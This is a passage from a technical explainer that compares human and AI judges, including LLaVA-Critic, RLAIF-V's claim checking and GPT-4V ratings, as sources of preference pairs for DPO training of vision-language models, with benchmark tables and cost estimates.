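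GPT-4o wrote the reasons for all the pairs, including those in which people had chosen the preferred answer. For these, it was given their choice and wrote an explanation, which may not match their actual reason. For example, a crowdworker may have chosen an answer because it had fewer hallucinations, while GPT-4o's explanation cites its detail. In *MM-RLHF*, GPT-4o instead expanded notes that the annotators had written themselves.

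The critic is given the image, the question, one or two answers and the grading instructions, and learns to reproduce the verdict and the reason token by token. A reward model like Sun and colleagues' scores every answer on one fixed scale, whereas LLaVA-Critic can follow different instructions for different tasks. Its training for this includes 30 templates for comparing pairs of answers. One template lists criteria such as the accuracy of objects, relationships and attributes, while another contains only a request for an expert opinion.

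Training LLaVA-OneVision-7B as a critic improved its choice between two answers in one test example. The image shows a handwritten seven, which one answer identifies correctly and the other describes as a cross. The original model chose the answer describing a cross, and the trained version, LLaVA-Critic-7B, chose the correct one.

The size of the improvement depends on what the critic has to rank. In a supplement to the paper, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the critic to rank thirteen models on seven benchmarks and compared its rankings with GPT-4o's. The average Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, was 0.91. If there are no ties, the critic and GPT-4o put about 96 per cent of model pairs in the same order. The original LLaVA-OneVision-7B had an average tau of 0.60, which corresponds to 80 per cent of pairs.

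Iterative DPO needs the critic to rank individual answers, which is harder than ranking whole models because the errors do not average out over many questions. On the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, LLaVA-Critic-7B matched human judgements on 69 per cent of pairs with a clear winner, compared with 55 per cent for the model it was trained from and 74 per cent for GPT-4o. On questions about charts, LLaVA-Critic-7B scored 49 per cent and GPT-4o 51 per cent, both close to chance.

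Xiong and colleagues also trained versions of the critic on parts of the data. The version trained only on single scores and the version trained only on pairs each reached 66 per cent agreement, against 69 per cent for the version trained on everything. The critic could thus learn most of the skill of comparing two answers from GPT-4o's scores alone. These experiments do not separate the human preferences from GPT-4V's, so the contribution of the human data remains unknown.

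### From twenty comparisons to one pair

LLaVA-Critic compares every pair of the policy's five answers to a question in both orders, which makes 5 × 4 = 20 comparisons. Both orders are necessary because a model's judgement can change when the two answers swap places.

Each comparison produces a relative score $a_{ij}$, which rates answer $j$ against answer $i$. One of the critic's prompts shows how a relative score can work: it fixes the first answer's score at 10 and asks for a score from 1 to 10 for the second. In the version of the paper published at the computer vision conference CVPR, the reward for answer $i$ is

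$$r_i = \sum_{k \neq i} a_{ki} - \sum_{l \neq i} a_{il}.$$

The first sum adds up the scores answer $i$ receives when the critic rates it against the others. The second adds up the scores the others receive when the critic rates them against answer $i$. The second sum is subtracted because the other answers score low when rated against a good one.

For the earlier question about the person riding a parked motorcycle, suppose that answer A points out that nobody is riding it, answer B says that the rider's gender is unclear, and answer C says that the rider is a woman. The scores below are invented. Each row gives the answer shown first, which has a fixed score of 10, and the columns give the scores of the answers shown second.

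| First answer | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| B | 10 | – | 7 | 17 |
| C | 10 | 9 | – | 19 |
| Column total | 20 | 17 | 12 | |

An answer's reward is its column total minus its row total:

- A: 20 − 13 = 7
- B: 17 − 17 = 0
- C: 12 − 19 = −7

A becomes the chosen answer, C becomes the rejected one, and B goes unused. With a plus sign in the formula, the totals would be 33 for A, 34 for B and 31 for C. The evasive answer B would then win, partly because A scored so well against it.

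The subtraction also removes a constant preference for one position. If the critic always gave the second answer one point too many, every row and column total in the example would rise by 2, so the rewards would stay the same. A preference for long answers does not cancel, because it raises a long answer's score when that answer comes second and lowers the scores of its shorter rivals when it comes first.

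This method keeps only the pair with the widest score gap out of the ten possible pairs. A wide gap makes it more likely that the chosen answer is better. It also makes any consistent bias more visible in the data, because an answer can reach the top or the bottom through the critic's errors as well as its own quality. If the critic favours length, for example, the longest answer will often be paired with one of the shortest.

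The critic's task here also differs from most of its training. It learned mainly from answers by twelve older models of very different strength, and the pairs from VLFeedback excluded answers of similar quality. In use, it has to rank five answers from one newer model, which are likely to be more alike. Comparing them twenty times reduces random errors but does not help if the critic misreads the image the same way each time.

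Running an open critic is cheap enough to make so many comparisons practical. Xiong and colleagues estimate that using LLaVA-Critic instead of GPT-4o saved about $690 over three rounds.

### Checking one claim at a time

RLAIF-V gives its judge a much smaller task. Yu and colleagues argue that a full answer is hard for an open model to assess because it contains many statements and because its structure can hide the incorrect ones. Their method therefore has a model check each statement separately:

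1. The policy answers the question several times.
2. A language model splits each answer into single factual claims and leaves out opinions.
3. It turns each claim into a yes-or-no question. "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
4. A vision-language model, which the team calls the labeller, looks at the image and gives a probability for "yes" and a probability for "no".
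5. The method counts the claims for which "no" is more likely. The answer's score is minus that number.

Splitting and rewording do not require the image, so a small text model can do both. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for this on 2,000 examples of each task from the 70-billion-parameter version. The labeller is usually LLaVA-NeXT with 34 billion parameters, and the policy is LLaVA 1.5 with 7 billion. Collecting the data for four rounds took 48 hours on eight GPUs, and training took 6 hours.

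To score a whole answer, a judge has to find the claims, check each one against the image, decide how serious the errors are and express all this in one number. It must also score consistently, so that a 4 means the same thing for every answer. To check a single claim, the judge only has to give a short answer to a question about the image, which vision-language models have had plenty of training to do.

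Counting also makes the ranking less sensitive to individual mistakes. Suppose two answers contain ten claims each, one false in the first and four in the second, and the labeller judges each claim correctly 90 per cent of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it has a 12 per cent chance of judging all twenty claims correctly, but it will put the two answers in the wrong order only about 2 per cent of the time. About 6 per cent of the time they will tie and produce no pair. The method works less well when answers are close in quality, or when the labeller makes related mistakes, such as rejecting every claim about an object it failed to detect.

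Related claims can distort the count even if the labeller judges each one correctly. An answer that invents a red car next to a tree may lose three points, for the car, its colour and its position, while an answer that gets the time on a clock wrong loses one.

Yu and colleagues also tried scoring answers by the share of claims that the labeller rejected, rather than their number. If a long answer has two rejected claims out of ten and a short one has one out of four, the short answer ranks higher by count, but the long one ranks higher by share, at 20 per cent against 25 per cent. People agreed with 96.7 per cent of the pairs based on the count and 83.3 per cent of those based on the share. One likely reason is that an answer can lower its share of errors by adding obvious true statements, without correcting anything.

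Counting errors tends to favour short answers, because an answer that says very little contains few errors. A policy trained on these pairs could learn to avoid hallucination by leaving out detail. To prevent this, the team discards pairs in which the chosen answer is too short, until chosen and rejected answers differ in average length by less than one word. Individual pairs can still differ by more. The filter also doesn't stop an answer from replacing facts with opinions, which add length but do not count as claims.

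### Why the answers come from identical conditions

RLAIF-V generates all its candidate answers with the same model, image, prompt and sampling settings, changing only the random seed. The answers therefore don't differ systematically before the labeller scores them, so any consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers must come from the scoring and filtering.

VLFeedback does not generate both answers in a pair under identical conditions. When GPT-4V's answer is preferred to one from a weaker model, the two differ in vocabulary, structure and length as well as accuracy, and DPO can lower its loss by learning any of these differences. Identical conditions remove much of what *RLHF-V* calls the superficial pattern $Y_s$. They do not remove the random variation $Y_n$, because two separate samples can still describe a picture in quite different words. Human corrections leave less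 of this random variation.

To test the idea, Yu and colleagues replaced the chosen answers in their pairs with human-corrected ones from the RLHF-V dataset. The corrected answers were more accurate, but the model trained on them hallucinated objects in 25.7 per cent of its image descriptions, up from 10.1 per cent. The team thinks the human edits introduced superficial patterns. But the replacement also made the chosen answers off-policy, so the test cannot separate the effect of style from the more general difficulty of learning answers that the policy would rarely write.

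Another benefit of sampling from the policy is that the rejected answers contain the policy's own mistakes. None of the answers in the RLHF-V dataset came from LLaVA 1.5 7B. Muffin generated 39 per cent of them and the original LLaVA 29 per cent. The team compared the models' scores on eight types of question in MMHal-Bench and found almost no correlation between either of these two models and LLaVA 1.5. Eight types are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that training against another model's errors may miss many of the policy's own.

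### How often people agree with the pairs

Yu and colleagues asked human evaluators to check pairs produced by different judges.

| How the judge worked | Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Checked single claims | LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 96.7% |
| Checked single claims | OmniLMM 12B | 90.0% |
| Scored whole answers | LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 66.7% |
| Rated whole answers for VLFeedback | GPT-4V | 92.3% |

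A pair counts as correct if the evaluators find the chosen answer at least as good as the rejected one, so ties count in the judge's favour and raise the percentages. If people considered a third of the pairs equal, a judge that chose at random would be counted correct on that third and on half of the rest, or 66.7 per cent in total. LLaVA-NeXT's scores for whole answers could therefore be little better than chance. Counting ties as correct may also help explain why GPT-4V gets 92.3 per cent here but only 76 per cent in Li and colleagues' own check.

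The samples may have been small. All the percentages for RLAIF-V's pairs are multiples of one-thirtieth, which would fit a test of 30 pairs. In that case, LLaVA-NeXT was right about 29 pairs when it checked claims and 20 when it scored whole answers. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between 96.7 and 92.3 per cent could be a difference of only one or two pairs.

The two ways of using LLaVA-NeXT also use different criteria. The long prompt for whole answers covers both helpfulness and trustworthiness, while checking claims measures only trustworthiness. Some of the improvement may therefore come from dropping the vaguer criterion rather than from splitting up the answer. Prompting the labeller to count the errors in a whole answer would separate these two effects.

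The comparison with GPT-4V is even less direct, because VLFeedback's pairs often set a strong model against a weak one, which makes the better answer easier to recognise, while RLAIF-V's pairs come from a single model and may differ in only one claim. On the other hand, GPT-4V had to weigh three criteria at once, and it made errors about the image that no rating scale could correct. Yu and colleagues found that it often misjudged which objects were present and how many there were. For their own benchmark, they had text-only GPT-4 grade answers using a detailed, human-checked description of each image, instead of having GPT-4V grade from the picture.

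## Which source of pairs trains the better model?

LLaVA-OneVision and LLaVA 1.5 both scored higher on conversation benchmarks when trained on LLaVA-Critic's rankings than when trained on rankings from a 2023 human-preference reward model. But the critic had learned from many of the same human comparisons as the reward model, so the result doesn't cleanly compare AI feedback with human feedback. In *MM-RLHF*, experts' rankings produced a better model than reward models' rankings did, but the experts ranked answers from much stronger models. In several of these experiments, the source of the answers seems to matter at least as much as the source of the rankings.

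### Different judges for the same model

Xiong and colleagues ran the most direct test, training LLaVA-OneVision with several judges and keeping the rest of the procedure the same. Every run started from the same fine-tuned model and used images and questions from the LLaVA-RLHF dataset. The judges were Sun and colleagues' reward model, LLaVA-Critic, and LLaVA-OneVision without critic training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they also used GPT-4o as a judge.

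GPT models grade the results, and higher scores are better. LLaVA-Wilder is a harder benchmark related to LLaVA-in-the-Wild, and LiveBench draws its questions from recent news and online forums.

| Model and judge | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | LLaVA-Wilder | WildVision-Bench | LiveBench | Video descriptions | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before DPO | 90.7 | 67.8 | 54.0 | 77.1 | 3.75 | 3.19 |
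| 7B, untrained LLaVA-OneVision | 98.6 | 70.9 | 66.6 | 84.0 | 3.77 | 3.79 |
| 7B, LLaVA-RLHF reward model | 97.5 | 70.3 | 64.1 | 83.1 | 3.84 | 4.01 |
| 7B, LLaVA-Critic | 100.3 | 71.6 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| 7B, GPT-4o | 100.6 | 71.3 | 67.1 | 86.4 | – | 3.79 |
| 72B, before DPO | 93.5 | 72.0 | 51.7 | 81.5 | 3.60 | 3.61 |
| 72B, LLaVA-RLHF reward model | 103.2 | 75.2 | 65.2 | 86.2 | 3.85 | 3.67 |
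| 72B, LLaVA-Critic | 104.4 | 75.9 | 70.0 | 88.5 | 3.86 | 3.77 |

The critic beats the reward model on five of the six benchmarks at 7B and on all six at 72B. The reward model leads only on MMHal-Bench at 7B, by 4.01 to 3.91. Sun and colleagues told their annotators to put accuracy first, which could explain its lead on a hallucination test. But the benchmark has only 96 questions, so the gap is about ten rating points in total. At 72B, the critic leads by the same margin.

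Pairs from any of these judges produce most of the improvement. On the four conversation benchmarks (the first four columns), the reward model achieves 66 to 81 per cent of the critic's gain at 7B. Untrained LLaVA-OneVision achieves 82 to 95 per cent, but does worse than the reward model on video descriptions and MMHal-Bench.

This is surprising, because untrained LLaVA-OneVision-7B agreed with people only slightly more often than chance on clear pairs in the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark. GPT-4o is a more accurate judge, but the model trained on its pairs was not clearly better than the one trained on the critic's. It scored higher on two of the five benchmarks they share and lower on three.

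One possible reason is that twenty comparisons per question average out many of a weak judge's random mistakes. The judges may also all reward the same easy change, such as writing longer, more organised answers. In one of Xiong and colleagues' examples, about a version of the Mona Lisa with a dog's face, the 72B model's answer grows from about 110 words in one paragraph to about 220 words in six.

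The critic beats self-judging by a small but consistent margin of 0.5 to 1.7 points on the conversation benchmarks. An earlier version of the critic, trained on 53,000 judgements instead of 113,000, beat self-judging on only four of the six benchmarks. Training the critic on more judgements therefore seems to help a little.

None of these scores has a margin of error. On WildVision-Bench's 500 questions, a simple win rate of about two-thirds has a standard error of about two percentage points. The critic's 0.7-point lead over self-judging on that benchmark could easily be due to chance, and its 3.2-point lead over the reward model is not decisive. The consistency across benchmarks is better evidence, although all six scores come from the same pair of trained models and may rise or fall together.

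The 72B comparison has no self-judging run. Self-judging might have done about as well as the critic at that size, because the untrained 72B model is a much better judge. It matched human judgements on 70 per cent of clear pairs, and training it as a critic raised this only to about 72 per cent.

### Why the critic's win is not a win for AI over people

LLaVA-RLHF, the dataset used to train the rival reward model, supplied the questions for DPO and most of LLaVA-Critic's human preferences. The training data for both judges therefore probably included human preferences about some of the DPO questions. The experiment is better described as comparing a judge trained on human preferences with one trained on human preferences and a large amount of GPT feedback.

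The reward model also starts from a 2023 version of LLaVA, while the critic starts from the newer and stronger LLaVA-OneVision. Some of the critic's advantage may therefore come from reading images better rather than from the labels it was trained on. A fairer test would use a reward model trained on the same human comparisons but starting from LLaVA-OneVision. *MM-RLHF* built such a model for its own experiments.

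The judging methods also differ. Even if the critic and the reward model had the same knowledge, the critic's twenty comparisons might give a more reliable ranking than the reward model's five separate scores.

The critic was also trained on grading prompts from four of the six benchmarks used here: LLaVA-in-the-Wild, LLaVA-Wilder, WildVision-Bench and MMHal-Bench. These prompts were used for about three-quarters of the single scores in its training data. A policy trained on the critic's rankings could therefore learn to give the kind of answers that the benchmarks' graders score highly.

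This overlap has probably inflated the critic's lead rather than created it. The critic also beats the reward model on the two benchmarks without the overlap, by 1.4 points at 7B and 2.3 at 72B on LiveBench, and very slightly on video descriptions. It loses on MMHal-Bench at 7B despite the overlap. But the LiveBench result doesn't rule out a more general bias, because a critic that has learned GPT-4o's preferences may have an advantage wherever a GPT model does the grading.

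### The same contest on an older model

Xiong and colleagues also compared five sources of labels on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5. In all five, the model generates its own candidate answers. In two, SIMA and CSR, the labels also come mainly from the model itself, though CSR adds a separate model that measures how well text matches an image. MME perception is a set of yes-or-no questions about what an image shows.

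| Source of labels | Questions | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | WildVision-Bench | LiveBench | MMHal-Bench | MM-Vet | MME perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaVA 1.5) | – | 63.4 | 20.4 | 45.6 | 1.94 | 31.1 | 1511 |
| LLaVA-RLHF reward model | 9,400 | 63.7 | 19.8 | 46.2 | 1.90 | 31.1 | 1508 |
| SIMA | 17,000 | 66.1 | 17.6 | 47.9 | 1.81 | 31.6 | 1508 |
| CSR | 15,000 | 71.1 | 20.0 | 45.0 | 1.96 | 33.9 | 1524 |
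| RLAIF-V | 33,800 | 72.7 | 19.2 | 50.4 | 3.04 | 26.7 | 1363 |
| LLaVA-Critic | 9,400 | 73.5 | 29.2 | 50.0 | 2.07 | 32.2 | 1500 |

The reward model makes almost no difference here, although it raised LLaVA-OneVision's score on LLaVA-in-the-Wild by 6.8 points. How much a judge helps therefore depends on the model it judges and on the training procedure. LLaVA-OneVision is stronger, so its five answers may include a good one for the judge to pick more often. It also trained for three rounds on new answers, whereas the critic's run on LLaVA 1.5 made three passes through its data.

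The critic and the reward model have the same number of questions, so they are the closest comparison in the table. The model trained on the critic's pairs scores almost ten points higher on LLaVA-in-the-Wild and more than nine points higher on WildVision-Bench. Every source except the critic leaves the model slightly worse on WildVision-Bench than before. However, that benchmark's grading prompt appears in 14,000 of the critic's training examples, so the overlap could affect this result more than any other.

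RLAIF-V reduces hallucination by far the most. Its MMHal-Bench score rises by 1.1, compared with 0.13 for the critic. But its MM-Vet score falls from 31.1 to 26.7, equivalent to losing about ten fully correct answers out of 218, and its MME perception score falls by almost 150 points.

RLAIF-V raised the model's score on MMStar, a benchmark of general ability, from 33.3 to 35.4, and Yu and colleagues concluded that the method improves accuracy without harming other abilities. Xiong and colleagues report the same two scores, so the studies do not contradict each other. Yu and colleagues' conclusion was too broad to rest on one general benchmark.

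The trade-off fits the way RLAIF-V scores answers. Its judge counts false claims, so it doesn't penalise an answer for leaving out a calculation that the question asked for. LLaVA-Critic, which also judges helpfulness, improves MM-Vet scores slightly but reduces hallucination much less. Which method ranks higher depends on how much weight one gives to MM-Vet performance and to reducing hallucination.

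### Human corrections or the model's own answers

Yu and colleagues also tested RLAIF-V directly against human feedback. They trained LLaVA 1.5 on the human corrections in the RLHF-V dataset, then on AI-ranked answers to the same questions. These runs, together with their test that swapped in human-corrected chosen answers, help separate the effects of the chosen and rejected answers. The percentages come from Object HalBench.

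| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Answers with a hallucinated object | Mentioned objects that are hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 54.5% | 27.8% |
| Human correction | Original answer, from another model | 28.5% | 12.3% |
| Human correction | LLaVA 1.5's own answer | 25.7% | 11.8% |
| LLaVA 1.5's own answer | LLaVA 1.5's own answer | 10.1% | 4.7% |

Human corrections cut the share of answers with hallucinated objects by almost half, and RLAIF-V cut it by more than four-fifths. The resulting shares differ by 18.4 percentage points. Replacing the rejected answers accounts for 2.8 of these points, and replacing the chosen answers with good answers that the model wrote itself accounts for the other 15.6.

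The breakdown is approximate because replacing the rejected answer in RLHF-V's pairs with one from LLaVA 1.5 makes the mistakes more relevant but also removes the close match between the two answers. These effects could partly cancel, so 2.8 points may understate the value of training against the model's own mistakes.

Human corrections look better when the model trained on them is closer to the one whose answers the annotators corrected. The original RLHF-V model, built on the 13-billion-parameter Muffin, hallucinated objects in 12.2 per cent of its answers on Object HalBench, compared with 10.5 per cent for the full version of RLAIF-V 7B. On the RLHF-V team's human-evaluated test, the share of answers with hallucinations fell by 19 percentage points for Muffin with RLHF-V and by 23 for LLaVA 1.5 with RLAIF-V. About half of Muffin's improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning before the corrections,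 so RLAIF-V is still ahead, but its lead is smaller than the gap between 10.1 and 28.5 per cent.

Yu and colleagues came closer to isolating the judge's effect when they compared claim checking with whole-answer scoring. They trained a model on each judge's pairs, keeping the rest of the method the same, and another on the same amount of VLFeedback data.

| How the judge worked | Who wrote the answers | Agreement with people | Answers with a hallucinated object |
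|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT scored whole answers | LLaVA 1.5 | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| OmniLMM checked claims | LLaVA 1.5 | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT checked claims | LLaVA 1.5 | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4V rated whole answers | VLFeedback's twelve models | 92.3% | 37.9% |

When LLaVA-NeXT scored whole answers, training barely reduced LLaVA 1.5's hallucination rate from its initial 54.5 per cent. When the same judge checked individual claims instead, the rate fell to 20.6 per cent. Among the pairs that LLaVA 1.5 wrote, closer agreement between the labels and human judgements was associated with fewer hallucinations after training. Judging can therefore make a large difference, although the judges in the LLaVA-OneVision experiment led to similar models.

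The contrast may arise partly because Yu and colleagues measured hallucinated objects, which a judge may miss even if it can recognise a well-organised answer. Another possible reason is that RLAIF-V's random choice of pairs is more sensitive to a judge's errors than Xiong and colleagues' method, which keeps only the best and worst answers after twenty comparisons.

VLFeedback's labels agreed with people slightly more often than OmniLMM's did, but training on them led to more hallucinated objects. This again suggests that pairs from other models are less useful, although the agreement figures come from small samples and GPT-4V was rating more than accuracy. On AMBER, a large hallucination test made up of yes-or-no questions, the VLFeedback model had lower accuracy than the OmniLMM model (72.8 against 75.2 per cent) but a higher F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses (82.6 against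 78.2).

### VLFeedback against human-labelled data

VLFeedback's main advantage over human datasets is its size. To control for this, Li and colleagues took 1,400 questions from VLFeedback and paired the highest- and lowest-rated answers to each. They trained Qwen-VL-Chat on these pairs and, separately, on the 1,400 human corrections in the original RLHF-V dataset.

The VLFeedback pairs improved scores on MME perception and MM-Vet but left those on MMHal-Bench and MME cognition, which covers arithmetic and other reasoning, about the same. RLHF-V's human corrections of hallucinations reduced hallucination on MMHal-Bench but lowered scores on MME cognition and MM-Vet. For LLaVA 1.5, the pairs labelled by the AI judge that checked only accuracy also lowered the MM-Vet score. The labelling criteria seem to explain both results better than whether a person or a model produced the labels.

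Li and colleagues' experiment with different amounts of data casts some doubt on the benefit from 1,400 pairs. With a fifth of VLFeedback, about 80,000 pairs, Qwen-VL-Chat scored 45.1 on MM-Vet, slightly below its original 45.7. The score reached 49.9 only with the full dataset. Choosing the best and worst answers may have made the set of 1,400 more effective, or the improvement may have been noise.

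Training on the full VLFeedback dataset improved Qwen-VL-Chat on all six of the team's main benchmarks. Sun and colleagues' LLaVA-RLHF, trained with 10,000 human comparisons, beat its starting model on only two of the six, MMHal-Bench and MME cognition. But VLFeedback has about forty times as many pairs, and the two projects used different base models and training methods. The results show that a large, varied dataset can improve a model across many benchmarks, but they don't show that GPT-4V's labels are better than human ones.

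A more revealing experiment tested different rules for choosing the winner among VLFeedback's answers. Under one rule the longest answer always won, and under another GPT-4V's answer always won. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to imitate GPT-4V's answers, without preference pairs.

| Training of Qwen-VL-Chat | MME perception | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1439 | 45.7 |
| DPO, longest answer chosen | 1334 | 46.8 |
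| DPO, GPT-4V's answer chosen | 1210 | 45.9 |
| DPO, GPT-4V's ratings | 1540 | 49.9 |
| Imitation of GPT-4V's answers | 1583 | 50.7 |

GPT-4V's ratings clearly beat both simple rules, so they contain useful information beyond an answer's length or author. The rules do not select exactly the same pairs, but all the answers come from one collection. The MME scores for the simple rules are low partly because the model, after learning to prefer GPT-4V's answers, tended to give detailed replies where the test required a particular format.

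Imitation scored even higher on both of these benchmarks, but it lowered scores on two reasoning tests, MathVista and MMMU, while DPO on GPT-4V's ratings raised them. Even so, strong answers can produce a large improvement without any ranking, which matters when comparing judges that were given answers of different quality.

### What the labels cost

Published costs use different units. VLFeedback's cost covers all the answers to a question, while Sun and colleagues' covers one comparison. A critic in iterative DPO may need twenty comparisons to find one pair, so the costs are easier to compare when converted to a cost per finished pair.

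| Source | Published cost | Approximate cost per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues' crowdworkers | 30 cents per comparison | 30 cents |
| *MM-RLHF*'s annotators | 6 to 8 minutes per long question | 17 to 22 cents |
| GPT-4o in place of LLaVA-Critic | $690 for three rounds | 2.4 cents |
| GPT-4V for VLFeedback | 0.4 cents per question | 0.08 cents |

The estimate for *MM-RLHF* assumes six pairs per question and pay of $10 an hour, the average rate that Yu and colleagues paid people to describe images for a benchmark. The estimate for GPT-4o assumes 9,400 questions per round.

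Li and colleagues put the cost of Sun and colleagues' labels at 50 cents, although Sun and colleagues give 30. Li and colleagues also say that GPT-4V costs about 1/45 as much as human annotation, but their own figures of 50 and 0.4 cents give a ratio of 1/125. Using 30 cents instead gives 1/75. GPT-4V is far cheaper on any of these figures, so the exact ratio matters little.

Open judges cost money to run too, though Xiong and colleagues describe LLaVA-Critic as free. RLAIF-V collected data for about 16,000 questions in 48 hours on eight GPUs. If a GPU costs $2 an hour, that is roughly 5 cents per question, including generating the answers.

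Human judges would cost far more than GPT-4o in iterative DPO. At Sun and colleagues' rate, the ten comparisons needed to rank five answers cost $3, so three rounds of 9,400 questions would cost about $85,000, compared with $690 for GPT-4o.

### When expert rankings win

The strongest evidence for human feedback comes from *MM-RLHF*, which trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B on pairs from several sources and tested it on a broad range of tasks. In one set of runs, the model wrote up to eight answers to each question in the MM-RLHF dataset, and reward models ranked them. In another, the model trained on the dataset's original pairs, which experts had ranked. A further run used LLaVA-RLHF's questions and the reward model that the team had retrained on its comparisons.

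The expert-ranked pairs produced a clearly better model. Using better reward models improved the results marginally, but the team still calls them "far inferior" to those from human-annotated pairs. This result deserves more weight than a comparison with one old reward model, because people ranked the answers directly and the questions included mathematics, charts and multiple choice as well as conversation.

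It also casts doubt on LLaVA-Critic as a general-purpose judge. On the team's 170 test pairs, the critic chose correctly 35 per cent of the time when comparing answers and 45 per cent when scoring them separately. GPT-4o was correct 74 per cent of the time and the team's own reward model 85 per cent. LLaVA-Critic was weakest on multiple-choice and short-answer questions, which differ most from its training data.

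A reward model trained on human rankings can therefore beat LLaVA-Critic by a wide margin, at least on data like its own. On a second benchmark, which covers general questions, hallucination and reasoning, GPT-4o averaged 62 per cent and the reward model 50. Which judge does best depends on the test, and neither human nor AI training data guarantees a better judge.

The training comparison is hard to interpret mainly because both the judge and the source of the answers changed. LLaVA-OneVision-7B wrote the answers that the reward models ranked, while much stronger models wrote most of those that the experts ranked. The team attributes part of the gap to this, since a small model may produce no correct answer to a hard question in eight attempts, leaving even a perfect judge without a good answer to choose.

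Training on the expert-ranked pairs may also involve imitation. In its main experiments, the team considered adding a supervised term to the DPO loss and chose the term's weight, between 0 and 1, by testing. Any weight above zero directly trains the 7B model to reproduce the chosen answers, most of which came from much stronger models. Li and colleagues' results show how far imitation alone can raise some scores.

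The advantage of expert rankings also looks smaller on conversation. Xiong and colleagues trained the same 7B model on its own answers, ranked by LLaVA-Critic, so the two teams' main results allow a rough comparison.

| Benchmark | Expert-ranked pairs | LLaVA-Critic, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-in-the-Wild | 90.7 → 97.9 | 90.7 → 100.3 |
| MMHal-Bench | 3.22 → 4.08 | 3.19 → 3.91 |
| MMStar | 61.8 → 62.6 | 61.7 → 62.3 |

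Neither source is clearly better on these three benchmarks. The teams may have used different GPT graders, and the expert-ranked run also adjusted the strength of each pair with a reward model, so small differences in score mean little. The MMHal-Bench score was higher after training on expert rankings, but the number of answers containing hallucinations stayed at 37 out of 96.

Expert-ranked pairs improved some skills that conversation data rarely covers. The score on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, rose from 62.3 to 69.3. The MathVista score rose by 2.5 points with one prompt and fell by 0.3 with another. LLaVA-Critic's runs have no results on these two tests, so expert rankings may help most on harder and more varied tasks, but the benefit could just as well come from the stronger models' answers.

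### How to isolate the judge

The comparison in *MM-RLHF* covers two of the four possible combinations of judge and author.

| | LLaVA-OneVision-7B wrote the answers | Stronger models wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Experts rank | Not in the comparison | Expert-ranked run |
| A reward model ranks | Self-sampled runs | Not in the comparison |

Running the other two would show where the advantage comes from. For example, the expert-ranked run might score 70 on a test and the self-sampled run 60. If a run that used a reward model to rank the stronger models' answers scored 69, the answers would explain almost all of the difference. If it scored 61, the experts' judgement would explain most of it.

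A cleaner test of the judges themselves could work as follows.

1. One model answers a fixed set of questions five times each. The questions include conversation, hallucination tests, charts and mathematics.
2. People, a human-preference reward model, an AI critic and the model itself all rank the same answers. The reward model and the critic start from the same base model, and the critic's training data contains no human preferences.
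3. Each judge's best and worst answers form a pair. Questions on which any judge calls a complete tie are left out for all of them, so that every training set has the same size.
4. Each set of pairs trains a fresh copy of the same model, with several random seeds and the same amount of tuning.
5. People who took no part in the ranking compare the resulting models without knowing which is which. Tests with known answers provide a check that does not depend on anyone's preferences.

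Two baseline judges would make the results easier to interpret. One would choose at random, to show how the scores change when the labels carry no information. The other would always prefer the longer answer. If a more elaborate judge did no better than the length rule, its reasoning would be adding little.

The researchers should also report how often the judges choose the same pair. If two judges agree on 80 per cent of questions, their training sets differ on only 20 per cent, so the resulting models would probably be similar. Examining the disagreements separately would show which judge was right more often and on what kind of question.

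Human ranking would be affordable for a single round. RLAIF-V uses 4,000 questions per round, so ten comparisons per question at 30 cents per comparison would cost $12,000.

After the first round, the model trained on each judge's choices would write different answers, so the judges would no longer be comparing the same pairs. To correct for this, the researchers could sample new answers from one of the trained models and give the same answers to every judge. This would measure each judge's effect in the second round separately from the effects of its first-round choices. A separate run in which each judge keeps judging its own model's answers would show how those effects build up.

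## How much does each further round add, and why?

Most of the improvement from iterative DPO comes in the first round. With LLaVA-Critic as the judge, that round produced 57 per cent of the total gain on conversation benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter model and 70 per cent for the 72-billion-parameter model. Later rounds usually added less, and a few scores fell.

If the judge's standards stay the same and training works perfectly, several rounds have the same effect as one round with a weaker constraint on how far the model can move from its starting point. In practice, each round also adds newly generated answers, more training and sometimes new questions. Most studies change several of these at once, so it is clearer how much a round adds than why.

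### Three rounds with LLaVA-Critic

Xiong, Wang and colleagues tested LLaVA-OneVision after every round. The first four benchmarks in the table measure conversation, while MM-Vet and MMStar measure more general abilities.

| Model and round | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | LLaVA-Wilder | WildVision-Bench | LiveBench | MMHal-Bench | MM-Vet | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, start | 90.7 | 67.8 | 54.0 | 77.1 | 3.19 | 57.5 | 61.7 |
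| 7B, round one | 96.7 | 70.6 | 60.5 | 81.2 | 3.62 | 54.5 | 62.1 |
| 7B, round two | 97.0 | 72.2 | 65.2 | 83.9 | 3.67 | 54.6 | 62.1 |
| 7B, round three | 100.3 | 71.6 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 3.91 | 54.4 | 62.3 |
| 72B, start | 93.5 | 72.0 | 51.7 | 81.5 | 3.61 | 63.7 | 66.1 |
| 72B, round one | 99.3 | 75.3 | 65.7 | 86.4 | 3.75 | 67.0 | 66.4 |
| 72B, round two | 104.1 | 75.6 | 68.4 | 86.6 | 3.75 | 66.7 | 66.5 |
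| 72B, round three | 104.4 | 75.9 | 70.0 | 88.5 | 3.77 | 67.1 | 66.4 |

On average across the four conversation benchmarks, the 7B model gained 4.9 points in the first round, 2.3 in the second and 1.4 in the third. The 72B model gained 7.0, 2.0 and 1.0.

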